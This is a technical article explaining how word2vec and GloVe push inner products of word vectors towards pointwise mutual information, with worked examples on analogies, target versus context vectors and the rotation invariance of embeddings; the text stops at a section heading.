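# How Inner Products Between Word Embeddings Encode Meaning and Relations

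## Word vectors, co-occurrence counts and analogies

A word embedding represents each word in a vocabulary as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Software computes the vectors from a large body of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. In a static word embedding, each word has one vector in every sentence, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverside or a lender. Two programs, word2vec (Google, 2013) and GloVe (Stanford University, 2014), made static embeddings popular. A typical vocabulary has n = 100,000 words or more, while a typical vector has only d = 300 numbers, where d is the dimension of the embedding.

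Newer language models, which compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, have replaced static embeddings in most practical applications. Researchers still study static embeddings because they are simple enough to analyse mathematically and because they show a striking regularity. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, call this structure the "natural precursor" of the linear patterns that researchers find inside large language models.

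### Counting neighbours

Word embeddings are built from counts of which words appear near each other. A context window defines "near" as within a few words on either side of a target word. With a window of two, the sentence "she poured hot coffee into a cup" pairs the target word "coffee" with four context words: "poured", "hot", "into" and "a". Sliding the window through the whole text produces millions or billions of pairs. The co-occurrence probability p(i, j) is the share of all pairs in which i is the target and j the context word. In 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", which became the motto for this approach.

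Raw counts are a poor guide to meaning, since "the" keeps company with nearly everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance:

PMI(i, j) = log [ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ]

Suppose a small corpus yields 1,000,000 pairs. "Coffee" is the target in 1,000 of them and "cup" is the context word in 2,000. If words were paired at random, we would expect the two to occur together in 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.002 = 2 pairs. They occur together in 40, which is 20 times as many, so their PMI is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. "The" is the context word in 50,000 pairs and occurs with "coffee" in 50. That is more than 40, but it is exactly the number expected by chance, so the PMI is zero. A word that occurs with "coffee" half as often as chance predicts has a PMI of about −0.7. If two words never occur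 together, their PMI is undefined because zero has no logarithm, so every practical method needs a way to handle such pairs. The PMI vector of a word lists its PMI values with all n words of the vocabulary.

Comparing two words through their neighbours can isolate one aspect of meaning. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) illustrated this in *GloVe* with "ice" and "steam", using a corpus of 6 billion words and punctuation marks. For each of four context words, they computed the probability of finding it near "ice", the probability of finding it near "steam", and the ratio of the two.

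| Context word | Probability near "ice" | Probability near "steam" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 0.00019 | 0.000022 | 8.9 |
| gas | 0.000066 | 0.00078 | 0.085 |
| water | 0.0030 | 0.0022 | 1.36 |
| fashion | 0.000017 | 0.000018 | 0.96 |

"Water" often occurs near both "ice" and "steam", and "fashion" rarely occurs near either, so the ratio of each word's probability near "ice" to its probability near "steam" is close to one. Only "solid" and "gas", which bear on the difference between ice and steam, produce ratios far from one. The logarithm of each ratio equals the PMI of "ice" with that context word minus the PMI of "steam" with it, because the overall frequency of the context word cancels. Subtracting one PMI vector from another therefore leaves large positive or negative entries at the context words that distinguish the two words, and small entries elsewhere. This suggests why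 subtracting word vectors might also give meaningful results.

### Inner products and cosines

The inner product of two vectors, also called the dot product, is the sum of the products of their matching components. For (2, 1) and (3, −1), it is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. It is large and positive when two long vectors point in much the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions, so doubling one vector does not change it, although the inner product doubles.

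### How word2vec and GloVe train their vectors

The usual form of word2vec is skip-gram with negative sampling. Skip-gram is the task of predicting the context words from the target word. Each word i has a target vector w_i, used when it is the target, and a context vector c_i, used when it is a neighbour. The original version converted the inner products of a target vector with every context vector into a probability distribution over the vocabulary. This requires a sum over all the words, often 100,000 to 10 million terms, at each step. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) replaced this with the task of telling real word pairs from random ones, which needs much less computation.

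Training starts from random vectors. For each real pair (i, j) in the text, the software draws k further context words at random and joins each of them to i, which gives k fake pairs. It feeds the inner product of each pair into the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and treats the result as the probability that the pair is real. It then adjusts the vectors slightly to increase

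log σ(w_i · c_j) + Σ log σ(−w_i · c_r)

where the sum runs over the k random words r. The adjustment raises the inner product of the real pair and lowers those of the fakes. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 fakes per real pair useful on small datasets and 2 to 5 sufficient on large ones. They drew the random words in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, which worked better than plain frequency or equal chances.

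Goldberg and Levy (2014) point out in *word2vec Explained* that without the fake pairs, training could make all the vectors identical, with inner products of about 40, and every pair would count as real with a probability of practically 1. They also offer a reason for giving each word two vectors, which earlier papers had not explained. The word "dog" seldom appears in its own context, so the pair (dog, dog) should have a low score. If "dog" had only one vector, that score would be the inner product of the vector with itself, which can never be negative.

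Some less visible choices in word2vec affect which words count as co-occurring. For each target word, it picks a window size at random between 1 and a set maximum, so close neighbours are paired with the target more often than distant ones. It also discards each occurrence of a frequent word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold of around 0.00001. A word that makes up 5% of the text loses almost 99% of its occurrences. Word2vec does this before forming the pairs, so, as Goldberg and Levy note, the window reaches content words that were originally further away, and the resulting similarities reflect topic more.

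GloVe counts first and trains afterwards. It tabulates how often each word j occurs in the context of each word i, a number X_ij, and then looks for vectors and per-word constants b_i and b′_j such that

w_i · c_j + b_i + b′_j ≈ log X_ij

Training minimises a weighted sum of the squared errors of this approximation. The weight rises with the count until the count reaches 100 and then stays level, so that very common pairs do not dominate. Pairs with a count of zero, which make up 75% to 95% of the table, get no weight, so it does not matter that their logarithms are undefined. Word2vec works through the text window by window and never builds a table, but Pennington and colleagues show that one can regroup the original skip-gram objective, a sum over windows, into a sum over word pairs weighted by their counts. Both programs therefore use the same pairwise statistics, and both push the inner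 product of a target vector and a context vector towards a logarithm of them (for word2vec, PMI less a constant).

Similarity and analogy tests, however, usually compare target vectors with each other, and neither training objective contains the inner product of two target vectors, so training gives these products meaning only indirectly. In 2014 Goldberg and Levy could offer only the intuition that the method yields good vectors because words sharing many contexts should become similar, and they called this explanation "very hand-wavy".

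### Squeezing a large table into short vectors

A table of PMI values for 100,000 words has 10 billion entries. If each word has a target vector and a context vector of 300 numbers each, the embedding has only 60 million numbers, so it can only approximate the table. Eigenvectors can show what such an approximation keeps.

An eigenvector of a square table is a list of numbers that multiplication by the table only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Take a vocabulary of two words and a symmetric table with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Multiplying the table by (1, 1) gives (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The two words have equal entries in the first eigenvector and differ only in the second. Scaling each eigenvector to length one and then multiplying it by the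 square root of its eigenvalue gives each word one coordinate per eigenvector, so the word vectors are (1.22, 0.71) and (1.22, −0.71). Their inner product is 1, and the inner product of each with itself is 2, as in the table.

Dropping the weaker eigenvector leaves both words with the single coordinate 1.22. Every inner product is then 1.5, so the embeddings no longer distinguish the two words. This is a low-rank approximation, which keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and discards the rest. With real text, the strongest eigenvectors already separate broad aspects of meaning. Korchinski and colleagues built embeddings in this way from Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and found that vector arithmetic began to solve analogies at a low dimension. Accuracy improved as they added eigenvectors, and it eventually levelled off when they used PMI, the logarithm of the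 co-occurrence ratio. Word2vec and GloVe do not compute eigenvectors, but they also have to represent words in a limited number of dimensions.

### King minus man plus woman

The "king" example dates from early 2013. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) credits it to a paper that Mikolov had written with Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig. The vectors in that paper came from a recurrent neural network, an older and more complicated kind of language model. *Efficient Estimation* introduced skip-gram and a large test of such analogies. To answer "big is to biggest as small is to what?", one computes biggest − big + small and finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result. The search excludes the three words in the question, which has some effect on what the scores mean.

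The test has 19,544 questions, 8,869 of them semantic (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway) and 10,675 syntactic (think is to thinking as read is to reading). Only exact matches count, so synonyms are marked wrong. The best skip-gram model, with 1,000 dimensions and trained on 6 billion words of news text, scored 65.6%, while several older sets of published vectors scored below 13%. GloVe later reached 75%. Skip-gram's answers were more mixed for looser relations, such as a country and its food. Given Japan and sushi as the example, the vectors matched Germany with bratwurst, which is plausible, but matched France with tapas, which are Spanish.

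The difference between the vectors of two related words, such as king − man, is called the offset or relation vector. If queen − woman is the same offset, the four vectors form a parallelogram. Mikolov and colleagues raised accuracy by about ten percentage points by replacing a single offset with the average offset of ten example pairs. Averaging would be expected to help if each offset were a common vector plus some noise.

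The result was surprising because the training data consist of word pairs, while an analogy involves four words, as Allen and Hospedales (2019) stress in *Analogies Explained*. The training objective also has no term that rewards parallelograms, and no one gives the software a definition of a capital city, yet Madrid − Spain + France lands nearer to Paris than to any other word. The pattern doesn't arise simply because words like "king" and "queen" often appear together. An analogy persists after researchers remove from the corpus data the word pairs that exemplify it, which is one of the established observations that Korchinski and colleagues set out to explain. Since recurrent networks, word2vec and GloVe all show the pattern, its source is more likely to be the statistics of language than a quirk of one algorithm.

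Rumelhart and Abrahamson had described this geometry forty years earlier, in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (1973). They proposed that people hold concepts in memory as points in a space, and that the ideal answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" lies at C + B − A. The closer an available answer is to that point, the more likely people are to choose it. As an illustration, they placed eight kinship terms at the corners of a cube, with son at (0, 0, 0), daughter at (0, 0, 1) and uncle at (1, 1, 0). For "son is to daughter as uncle is to what?", the rule gives (1, 1, 1), the corner for aunt.

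They tested the model on 30 mammals. The psychologist Nancy Henley had asked people to rate how different each pair was, and had found that three dimensions fitted the ratings reasonably well. Thirty-five students then ranked four possible answers to each of 30 problems, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?". The answer nearest the ideal point received 70.9% of the first choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The model also predicts that people will make similar choices in quite different analogies that share an ideal point, and a follow-up experiment supported this. The space in these experiments came from people's judgements of similarity, but in 2013 researchers reported parallelograms in a space computed from text alone.

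### Two claims about vectors and meaning

The theory that grew out of these findings makes two claims. The first is that the meaning of words lies in the pattern of inner products between their vectors, and the individual coordinates need not stand for anything. The second is that a relation such as "man is to king" corresponds to a transformation that takes one word's vector to the other's. The claims are separable, because inner products could capture how words resemble each other even if the step from a country's vector to its capital's pointed in a different direction for each country.

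The claim about relations has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a single vector u satisfies w_y − w_x ≈ u for all pairs (x, y) that stand in the relation. Allen and Hospedales distinguish this from the weaker claim that four particular words form a parallelogram. One example pair determines u, and any other pair can then refute the strong claim. Some relations, such as being opposites, cannot satisfy it. If adding u led from "hot" to "cold" and also from "cold" back to "hot", then u would have to be zero and the two words would share a vector.

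Human judgements also suggest that offsets suit some relations better than others. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) collected ratings of how similar the relations in two word pairs are, for more than 5,000 comparisons across ten types of relation. They compared these ratings with the cosine between the pairs' offsets in word2vec and GloVe. The cosine matched the ratings best for relations like that of soldier to gun, and failed completely to match them for synonyms and contrasts.

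The weak form requires only a linear map, given by a matrix A and possibly an added vector u, such that w_y ≈ A w_x + u for every pair in the relation. The strong form is the special case in which A leaves every vector unchanged. The weak form is easy to satisfy because A has so many adjustable entries, 90,000 when d = 300. At that size, for any 300 or fewer pairs whose starting vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some matrix maps each word exactly to its partner, even if the pairing is random. A linear map is therefore evidence about a relation only if it also works for pairs not used to fit it.

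## What the inner product of two word vectors measures

Later in 2014, Levy and Goldberg's *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* showed that word2vec pushes the inner product of a target vector and a context vector towards the PMI of the two words minus a constant, and derived that constant.

### The optimal inner product in word2vec

X_ij is again the count of the pair (i, j). X_i is the number of pairs with i as the target, X_j the number with j as the context word, and T the number of all pairs. Word2vec draws k random context words for each real pair, so it joins i to kX_i random words altogether. If it draws them in proportion to their frequency, about kX_iX_j/T of them are the word j. Writing x for the inner product w_i · c_j, the part of the objective that depends on this pair of words is

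X_ij log σ(x) + (k X_i X_j / T) log σ(−x)

Its derivative with respect to x is

X_ij σ(−x) − (k X_i X_j / T) σ(x)

The first term is the upward pull of the real pairs and the second is the downward push of the fakes. The objective is at its maximum where the two balance. Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, this happens when e^x = X_ij T / (k X_i X_j). Taking logarithms gives

w_i · c_j = PMI(i, j) − log k

In the small corpus of the previous section, "coffee" and "cup" occur together 40 times, against 2 expected by chance. With k = 5, training also produces about 10 fake pairs of "coffee" and "cup". Since 40 of the 50 examples are real, the best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is 0.8. The sigmoid equals 0.8 at log 4, so the optimal inner product is about 1.39, which is the PMI of 3.00 minus log 5. "Coffee" and "the" occur together 50 times, exactly as often as chance predicts, and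 training adds about 250 fakes. The optimal inner product for that pair is −1.61, even though the two words are statistically unrelated.

PMI appears in this result because of the fake pairs. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, points out that the original skip-gram, which predicted context words directly, has a different optimum, the logarithm of p(j|i), where p(j|i) is the probability of finding j near i. Under that objective, "the" would have a large inner product with almost every word. Negative sampling therefore changes the statistic that the vectors encode, as well as saving computation. Drawing the fakes according to frequency to the power 3/4 changes it slightly more, because the adjusted frequency replaces p(j) in the PMI formula.

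The formula has no finite value for pairs that never occur. If X_ij = 0, only the term that lowers the inner product remains, so the objective keeps improving as the inner product falls towards minus infinity. *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators* (2023) stresses that a PMI table computed from a real corpus has many such infinite entries, to which most of linear algebra does not apply. Levy and Goldberg note that replacing these entries with zeros is inconsistent, because two frequent words that occur together once get a negative entry, while two equally frequent words that never occur together get zero, which is higher. A common alternative is positive PMI, which replaces every negative value with zero.

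Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a substitute that is always finite:

M(i, j) = [p(i, j) − p(i)p(j)] / ½[p(i, j) + p(i)p(j)]

For words that occur together twice as often as chance predicts, M is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69. The two measures diverge for strong associations, such as "coffee" and "cup", which have an M of 1.81 and a PMI of 3.00. Two words that never occur together have an M of −2.

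### Fewer dimensions than words

The derivation assumes that each inner product can take its optimal value independently of the others. That requires roughly as many dimensions as words. The rank of a table is the number of linearly independent rows it has, and a table of inner products between d-dimensional vectors has a rank of at most d. Allen notes that the PMI table typically has full rank, so for a large vocabulary its rank is 100,000 or more.

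The gradient determines which low-rank approximation training finds. Let S_ij stand for PMI(i, j) − log k. Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019), in *What the Vec?*, derive an expression equivalent to the following for the direction in which training moves the target vector w_i, averaged over the corpus:

Σ_j [p(i, j) + k p(i)p(j)] × [σ(S_ij) − σ(w_i · c_j)] × c_j

The first bracket is a weight that is larger for frequent words. The second is the current error for the pair. With enough dimensions, every error could be zero. With d = 300, training stops changing w_i when this sum is zero in each of the 300 dimensions. That puts only 300 conditions on 100,000 errors, so individual errors can persist as long as their weighted effects cancel.

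The sigmoid also gives different weights to errors of the same size. If the inner product is 0 and should be 1, the second bracket is 0.23, but if it is 5 and should be 6, the bracket is only 0.004. Allen and colleagues therefore describe the word vector as a non-linear projection of the word's row in the shifted PMI table.

Levy and Goldberg measured how far word2vec's objective was from its theoretical optimum after training on English Wikipedia (1.5 billion words and punctuation marks, with a vocabulary of 189,533). With k = 5 negative samples, the deviation was 39.3% at 100 dimensions, 36.0% at 500 and 7.1% at 1,000. With k = 15, it was below 8% at all three sizes.

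Word vectors that fit the PMI table more closely are not always more useful. Levy and Goldberg also used the rows of the table themselves as word vectors, after subtracting log k and replacing negative values with zero. These very long vectors came within 0.0001% of the optimum, but on a test of 7,118 grammatical analogies the best version scored 46.6%, while word2vec scored 62.7% with 1,000 dimensions. On the large mixed set of analogies, the table scored 65.5% and word2vec 61.9%, and on two tests of word similarity the methods scored about the same. Levy and Goldberg conjecture that word2vec does well on grammar because it gives frequent pairs more weight, and grammatical analogies depend on common words such as "the" and "had". The PMI formula gives the value that training moves each inner product towards, but the compression and the weighting also affect how useful the vectors are.

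### The effect of the log k shift

The constant log k lowers every target–context product by the same amount, which is 1.6 for k = 5 and 2.7 for k = 15. Allen and colleagues note that this shift is comparable in size to the PMI values. With k = 5, two words must occur together more than five times as often as they would by chance for their optimal inner product to be positive.

At the optimum, subtracting one target vector from another cancels the shift, because (w_a − w_b) · c_j = PMI(a, j) − PMI(b, j) for any k. The shift therefore does not affect offsets between words or the analogies built from them.

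Setting k = 1 would remove the shift but would give the model fewer fake pairs to learn from. In Levy and Goldberg's tests, raising k from 1 to 15 improved word2vec's score on the mixed analogies from 54.0% to 61.9%. Its correlation with human ratings on WordSim353, a set of 353 word pairs, rose from 0.633 to 0.666. Allen and colleagues suggest drawing k fake pairs per real pair but dividing their contribution to the loss by k. This keeps the larger sample and moves the optimum to plain PMI.

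### GloVe's inner products

Pennington and colleagues arrived at GloVe's formula from the probability ratios in their "ice" and "steam" example. They looked for a function that would turn word vectors into such ratios, and required it to depend only on the inner product of the difference w_ice − w_steam with a context vector. The exponential function meets this requirement because it turns the subtraction of inner products into the division of probabilities. It gives

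w_i · c_j = log p(j|i) = log X_ij − log X_i

This equation includes X_i but not X_j, so it treats the two words differently, even though i occurs near j exactly as often as j occurs near i. Pennington and colleagues therefore replaced log X_i with an adjustable constant b_i for the target word and added a second constant b′_j for the context word. This gives the formula in the previous section, w_i · c_j + b_i + b′_j ≈ log X_ij.

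PMI can be written in the same terms: PMI(i, j) = log X_ij − log X_i − log X_j + log T. If the two constants add up to log X_i + log X_j − log T, GloVe's inner product is the PMI, with no shift. Training does not force the constants to have this sum. Adding the same vector v to every target vector changes each inner product w_i · c_j by v · c_j, which depends only on the context word, so a change in b′_j can cancel it and the fit stays the same. GloVe's loss therefore does not determine where the target vectors lie relative to the origin, and the cosine between two of them depends on that position.

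Differences between target vectors can be interpreted more reliably. At the optimum, the inner product of w_ice − w_steam with the context vector of "solid" is log 8.9, or about 2.2, plus a constant that is the same for every context word. For "gas" it is about −2.5 plus the same constant. Word2vec and GloVe therefore give the same inner products for the difference between two target vectors, apart from this constant, even though their inner products for individual target vectors can differ.

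### Why target and context vectors cannot be equal

PMI is symmetric, so its value for "coffee" and "cup" is the same whichever word is the target. This symmetry does not guarantee that training will give each word the same vector as a target and as a context. Goldberg and Levy note that "dog" seldom appears in its own context, which illustrates a more general obstacle to using one vector for both roles.

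If w_i = c_i for every word, the table of target–context products is a Gram matrix, the table of all inner products within a single set of vectors. A Gram matrix cannot have a negative eigenvalue. If we multiply each word's vector by a number and add the results, the inner product of the sum with itself is a squared length, so it is never negative. If the matrix had a negative eigenvalue, using the entries of its eigenvector as the numbers would give a negative squared length. According to Allen and colleagues, PMI tables from real text typically have negative eigenvalues, and no single set of vectors can reproduce such a table.

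For example, suppose a vocabulary has only two words, "coffee" and "cup", and each has a PMI of −1 with itself and 2 with the other. Multiplying the matrix of these values by (1, 1) gives (1, 1), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−3, 3), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −3. The recipe in the previous section scales each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, but −3 has no real square root.

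The solution in *What the Vec?* is to use the square root of the absolute value, which is √3 here, and then to reverse the sign of that coordinate in the context vectors:

| Word | Target vector | Context vector |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | (0.71, 1.22) | (0.71, −1.22) |
| cup | (0.71, −1.22) | (0.71, 1.22) |

The target vector of "coffee" has an inner product of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 with the context vector of "cup" and 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 with the context vector of "coffee", both as required.

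For a full vocabulary, one keeps the d eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. The matrix W has one row for each of these eigenvectors and one column for each word. C is the same as W except that every row belonging to a negative eigenvalue has the opposite sign. Among all pairs of matrices with d rows, this pair reproduces the PMI table with the smallest total squared error. Other pairs do equally well, since one can stretch the target vectors and shrink the context vectors to match, but the sign-flipped pair takes about half as many numbers to specify. Word2vec minimises a different loss, so its vectors should resemble this solution only roughly.

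Assylbekov and Takhanov (2019), in *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions*, reach the same relationship from different assumptions. They assume that word vectors are random draws from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, and that a single rotation or reflection Q turns every target vector into its context vector. Because PMI is symmetric, applying Q twice must leave a vector approximately unchanged. In suitable coordinates, Q therefore either keeps each coordinate or reverses its sign. The PMI table in this model behaves like a symmetric table of random noise, so they conclude that Q reverses about half of the coordinates.

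The figure of one half depends on the randomness assumption, which is doubtful. Allen and colleagues prove that PMI vectors cannot spread evenly in all directions, since none can have only positive entries. That would require one word's presence to make every other word more likely, which is impossible. The sign-flipped solution follows from the symmetry of PMI and the presence of at least one negative eigenvalue, so it does not depend on the randomness assumption.

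### Three inner products compared

Training fits inner products between target and context vectors, and most tests use inner products between target vectors. Some applications instead average each word's two vectors, a_i = (w_i + c_i)/2, and compare these averages. We can calculate what each of the three choices recovers under the sign-flipped solution.

We need two error terms, E and F. E is the part of the PMI value lost when we discard the weaker eigenvectors. F is the contribution of the remaining negative eigenvalues. In the two-word example, we keep every eigenvector, so E is zero. F for "coffee" and "cup" is 1.5.

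| Inner product | Value | "Coffee" and "cup" |
|---|---|---|
| Target with context | PMI − E | 2 |
| Mean with mean | PMI − E − F | 0.5 |
| Target with target | PMI − E − 2F | −1 |

The target–context product contains each eigenvalue with its proper sign, so its only error comes from compression. The target–target product reverses no signs, so it counts every negative eigenvalue as positive. This removes the negative eigenvalues' contribution, F, and adds its opposite, for a total error of 2F. In the mean vectors, the coordinates with opposite signs cancel, so the negative eigenvalues drop out and the error is F.

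Allen and colleagues describe the target–target product as an overestimate of PMI. This is always true of a word's product with itself, because F is then zero or negative. For two different words, F can be positive or negative, and in the example the target–target product is 3 too low.

The target–target product is a poor estimate of PMI, but it can still be a good measure of how similar two words' patterns of association are. In the example, the PMI vector of "coffee" is (−1, 2) and that of "cup" is (2, −1). The two words are strongly associated with each other but have different patterns of association, and the inner product of their PMI vectors is −4. Their target–target product is also negative, which reflects a general relationship between the two products. The inner product of two PMI vectors is a sum over the eigenvectors of the PMI matrix, each weighted by the square of its eigenvalue.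 The target–target product is the same sum over only the eigenvectors that the embedding keeps, each weighted by the absolute value of its eigenvalue instead. Both products compare the words' whole patterns of association, whereas the target–context product estimates how strongly the two words are associated with each other. The target–target product should therefore reflect similarity, as between "coffee" and "tea", and the target–context product should reflect relatedness, as between "coffee" and "cup".

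### Human judgements of relatedness and similarity

In *Querying Word Embeddings for Similarity and Relatedness*, Torabi Asr, Zinkov and Jones (2018) tested whether people's judgements follow this division. They trained 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors on English Wikipedia and computed cosines between target vectors, between target and context vectors, and between the averaged vectors. They compared the cosines with two datasets.

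The first set was SimLex-999, whose raters were told to judge similarity and ignore relatedness. "Clothes" and "closet" score 1.96 in SimLex-999 but 8.00 in WordSim353, which does not separate similarity from relatedness. For the second set, psychologists had given people the names of 100 objects and asked for related words that did not name similar things. This produced 1,169 pairs, each scored by the number of times people gave that response.

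With a window of 3 words, the cosine between target vectors had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the SimLex ratings, compared with 0.34 for the cosine between target and context vectors. On the relatedness data, target–context cosines did better, with a correlation of 0.26 compared with 0.23 for target–target cosines at a window of 10. They also did better on the related pairs of WordSim353, with 0.69 compared with 0.63 at a window of 6. When Torabi Asr and colleagues repeated the main tests with GloVe, target–target cosines were again better for similarity in most settings and target–context cosines better for relatedness.

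The target vectors nearest to the target vector of "house" are those of "mansion", "farmhouse" and "cottage", which are kinds of house. The context vectors nearest to it are those of "barn", "residence", "estate", "dining", "room", "stables", "fireplace", "family" and "kitchen". People who responded to "house" also named "fireplace", "family" and "kitchen", along with words such as "door" and "roof" that were not among the model's top candidates.

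The division is a tendency with many exceptions. For example, "residence" is nearly a synonym of "house", but it appears among the context vectors. The correlations with the relatedness data are all low, and on average only one human response per object appeared among the model's 30 nearest words. Similar things are often also related, so no test of this kind can completely separate similarity from relatedness.

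One result does not fit the sign-flipped solution, under which the object's target vector and the response's context vector should have the same inner product as the object's context vector and the response's target vector. In the relatedness data, with a window of 10, the first inner product correlated at 0.26 and the second at 0.20. Torabi Asr and colleagues relate this to the direction of human associations: "stork" makes people think of "baby" far more often than the reverse. PMI is symmetric, so it cannot capture this difference. However, word2vec's standard settings treat target and context words slightly differently. They draw fakes in proportion to frequency to the power 3/4, which raises the optimal inner products of frequent context words, and people may also tend to respond with frequent words. The asymmetry was not clear with GloVe, which draws no fakes.

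### How much separate context vectors improve the scores

Allen and colleagues tested the choice of loss and the relation between W and C. They trained three sets of 500-dimensional vectors on text8, a sample of about 17 million words from Wikipedia. For the first set, they used word2vec's loss with five fakes per real pair. For the other two, they minimised the plain squared difference between inner products and PMI values, with −1 in place of missing values. W and C had to be equal in one of these two sets and could differ in the other. Relatedness and similarity scores are rank correlations with human ratings from WordSim353, and the analogy score is the proportion of correct answers on the large mixed set. All scores are averages over three runs.

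| Loss | Target and context vectors | Relatedness | Similarity | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | separate | .628 | .703 | .283 |
| Least squares | equal | .721 | .786 | .411 |
| Least squares | separate | .727 | .791 | .425 |

Least squares with separate vectors scores about 0.1 higher than the word2vec loss on both correlations and 14 percentage points higher on analogies. Allen and colleagues attribute this to the linear projection. Under least squares, each target vector is a fixed linear function of the word's PMI vector, so sums and differences of PMI vectors carry over to the embeddings. But the two losses also differ in how they weight word pairs. The word2vec loss gives more weight to frequent pairs, while this version of least squares weights all pairs equally.

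The corpus is also small, and word2vec's 28% on analogies is less than half of what it achieves with billions of words. Levy and Goldberg found the opposite ranking on their much larger corpus, where an unweighted least-squares factorisation did worse than word2vec on analogies. However, they replaced all negative and missing values with zero, discarding information that Allen and colleagues kept. These two experiments do not show which loss is better in general.

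Allowing W and C to differ improves all three scores, as the theory predicts, but only by 0.006, 0.005 and 1.4 percentage points. Such small gains suggest that, for these tests, most of the useful information lies in the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, which equal W and C can represent. Requiring W and C to be equal may do more harm under word2vec's own loss. Assylbekov and Takhanov cite two earlier studies in which it made the word vectors worse. The log k shift may explain this, because subtracting a constant from the whole table adds a strong negative component that equal W and C cannot represent.

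### Word2vec's narrow cone

The same negative component may help explain an odd feature of word2vec's vectors. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson (2017) trained 50-dimensional vectors on text8 with a vocabulary of about 70,000 words. They compared 400 words, from very common to rare, with the average of their target vectors. All the target vectors had large positive inner products with this average, so they lie in a narrow cone instead of spreading through the space. The context vectors pointed the opposite way, and almost all target–context inner products were negative. GloVe's vectors showed no such opposition, and their position relative to the average depended mainly on word frequency.

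Mimno and Thompson attribute the cone to the fake pairs. At the start of training, all inner products are near zero, and each fake pair has as much influence as a real one. With five fake pairs for every real pair, training first pushes the target and context vectors apart. Mimno and Thompson varied the number of fake pairs per real pair from 1 to 15, with ten runs for each value. The more fake pairs they used, the higher the target vectors' average inner product with their mean. Window size and dimension had much less effect.

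The sign-flipped solution has a similar effect. A table with −log k in every cell has only one eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue. Its entries are the same for every word, and its eigenvalue is negative when k > 1. If training gives this component its own coordinate, that coordinate is √(log k) in every target vector and −√(log k) in every context vector. The shift then lowers each target–context inner product by log k but raises each target–target inner product by the same amount. In a real table, this component mixes with the PMI values, so the calculation is only approximate.

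A shared component of this kind raises the cosines between target vectors. With k = 5, for example, the component adds 1.61 to the inner product of every pair of target vectors. If the remaining parts of two words' vectors are at right angles and each has a squared length of 1.61, the words' cosine is 1.61/3.22 = 0.5, although nothing specific to the two words connects them. Zero is therefore not the baseline cosine for unrelated words in word2vec, and the same cosine can mean different things in embeddings trained with different numbers of fakes.

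The order of the cosines is more robust. Mimno and Thompson subtracted the average vector from every word and repeated two similarity tests, SimLex and MEN, which depend only on ranking. The correlation with human ratings fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on SimLex and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on MEN. Under the sign-flipped solution, the shared component has opposite signs in a word's target and context vectors, so averaging the two also cancels it. Subtraction cancels the shared component in an offset such as king − man, but adding "woman" to the offset brings it back. An analogy score, which looks for the word with the highest cosine to that sum, can therefore still depend on it slightly.

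## Whether meaning lies in the coordinates or in the pattern of inner products

The theory's first claim is that meaning lies in inner products, not in individual coordinates. The point about coordinates follows from simple geometry, but the point about inner products needs a qualification. Training determines the inner products of target vectors with context vectors, but only partly determines those between target vectors.

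### Rotating the vectors

Suppose four words have two-dimensional vectors: "man" (1, −1), "woman" (−1, −1), "king" (1, 1) and "queen" (−1, 1). The first coordinate stands for gender and the second for royalty. If we rotate all four vectors by 45 degrees, "man" moves to (1.41, 0), "woman" to (0, −1.41), "king" to (0, 1.41) and "queen" to (−1.41, 0). Each coordinate now mixes gender with royalty, but every length, angle and inner product is unchanged.

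Conversely, a Gram matrix fixes a set of vectors up to rotation and reflection. Suppose that x_1, …, x_n and y_1, …, y_n have the same Gram matrix. The squared length of a weighted sum depends only on the weights and the inner products. For example, the squared length of 2x_1 − x_2 is 4x_1·x_1 − 4x_1·x_2 + x_2·x_2. The same weights therefore give sums of equal length in both sets, and if a sum of the x's is zero, so is the corresponding sum of the y's. So the rule sending each x_i to y_i extends consistently to all weighted sums. It preserves lengths and angles, so it is a rotation, a reflection or a combination of the two.

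The coordinates therefore contain no information about the words that is missing from the inner products. Some axes are easier to interpret, such as the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, but these also come from the inner products. The axes that the software produces are arbitrary. According to *Word Embeddings* (2020), each training run orients the space at random, so all earlier studies of embedding stability compared quantities that rotation does not change, such as cosines.

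### The larger freedom in word2vec and GloVe

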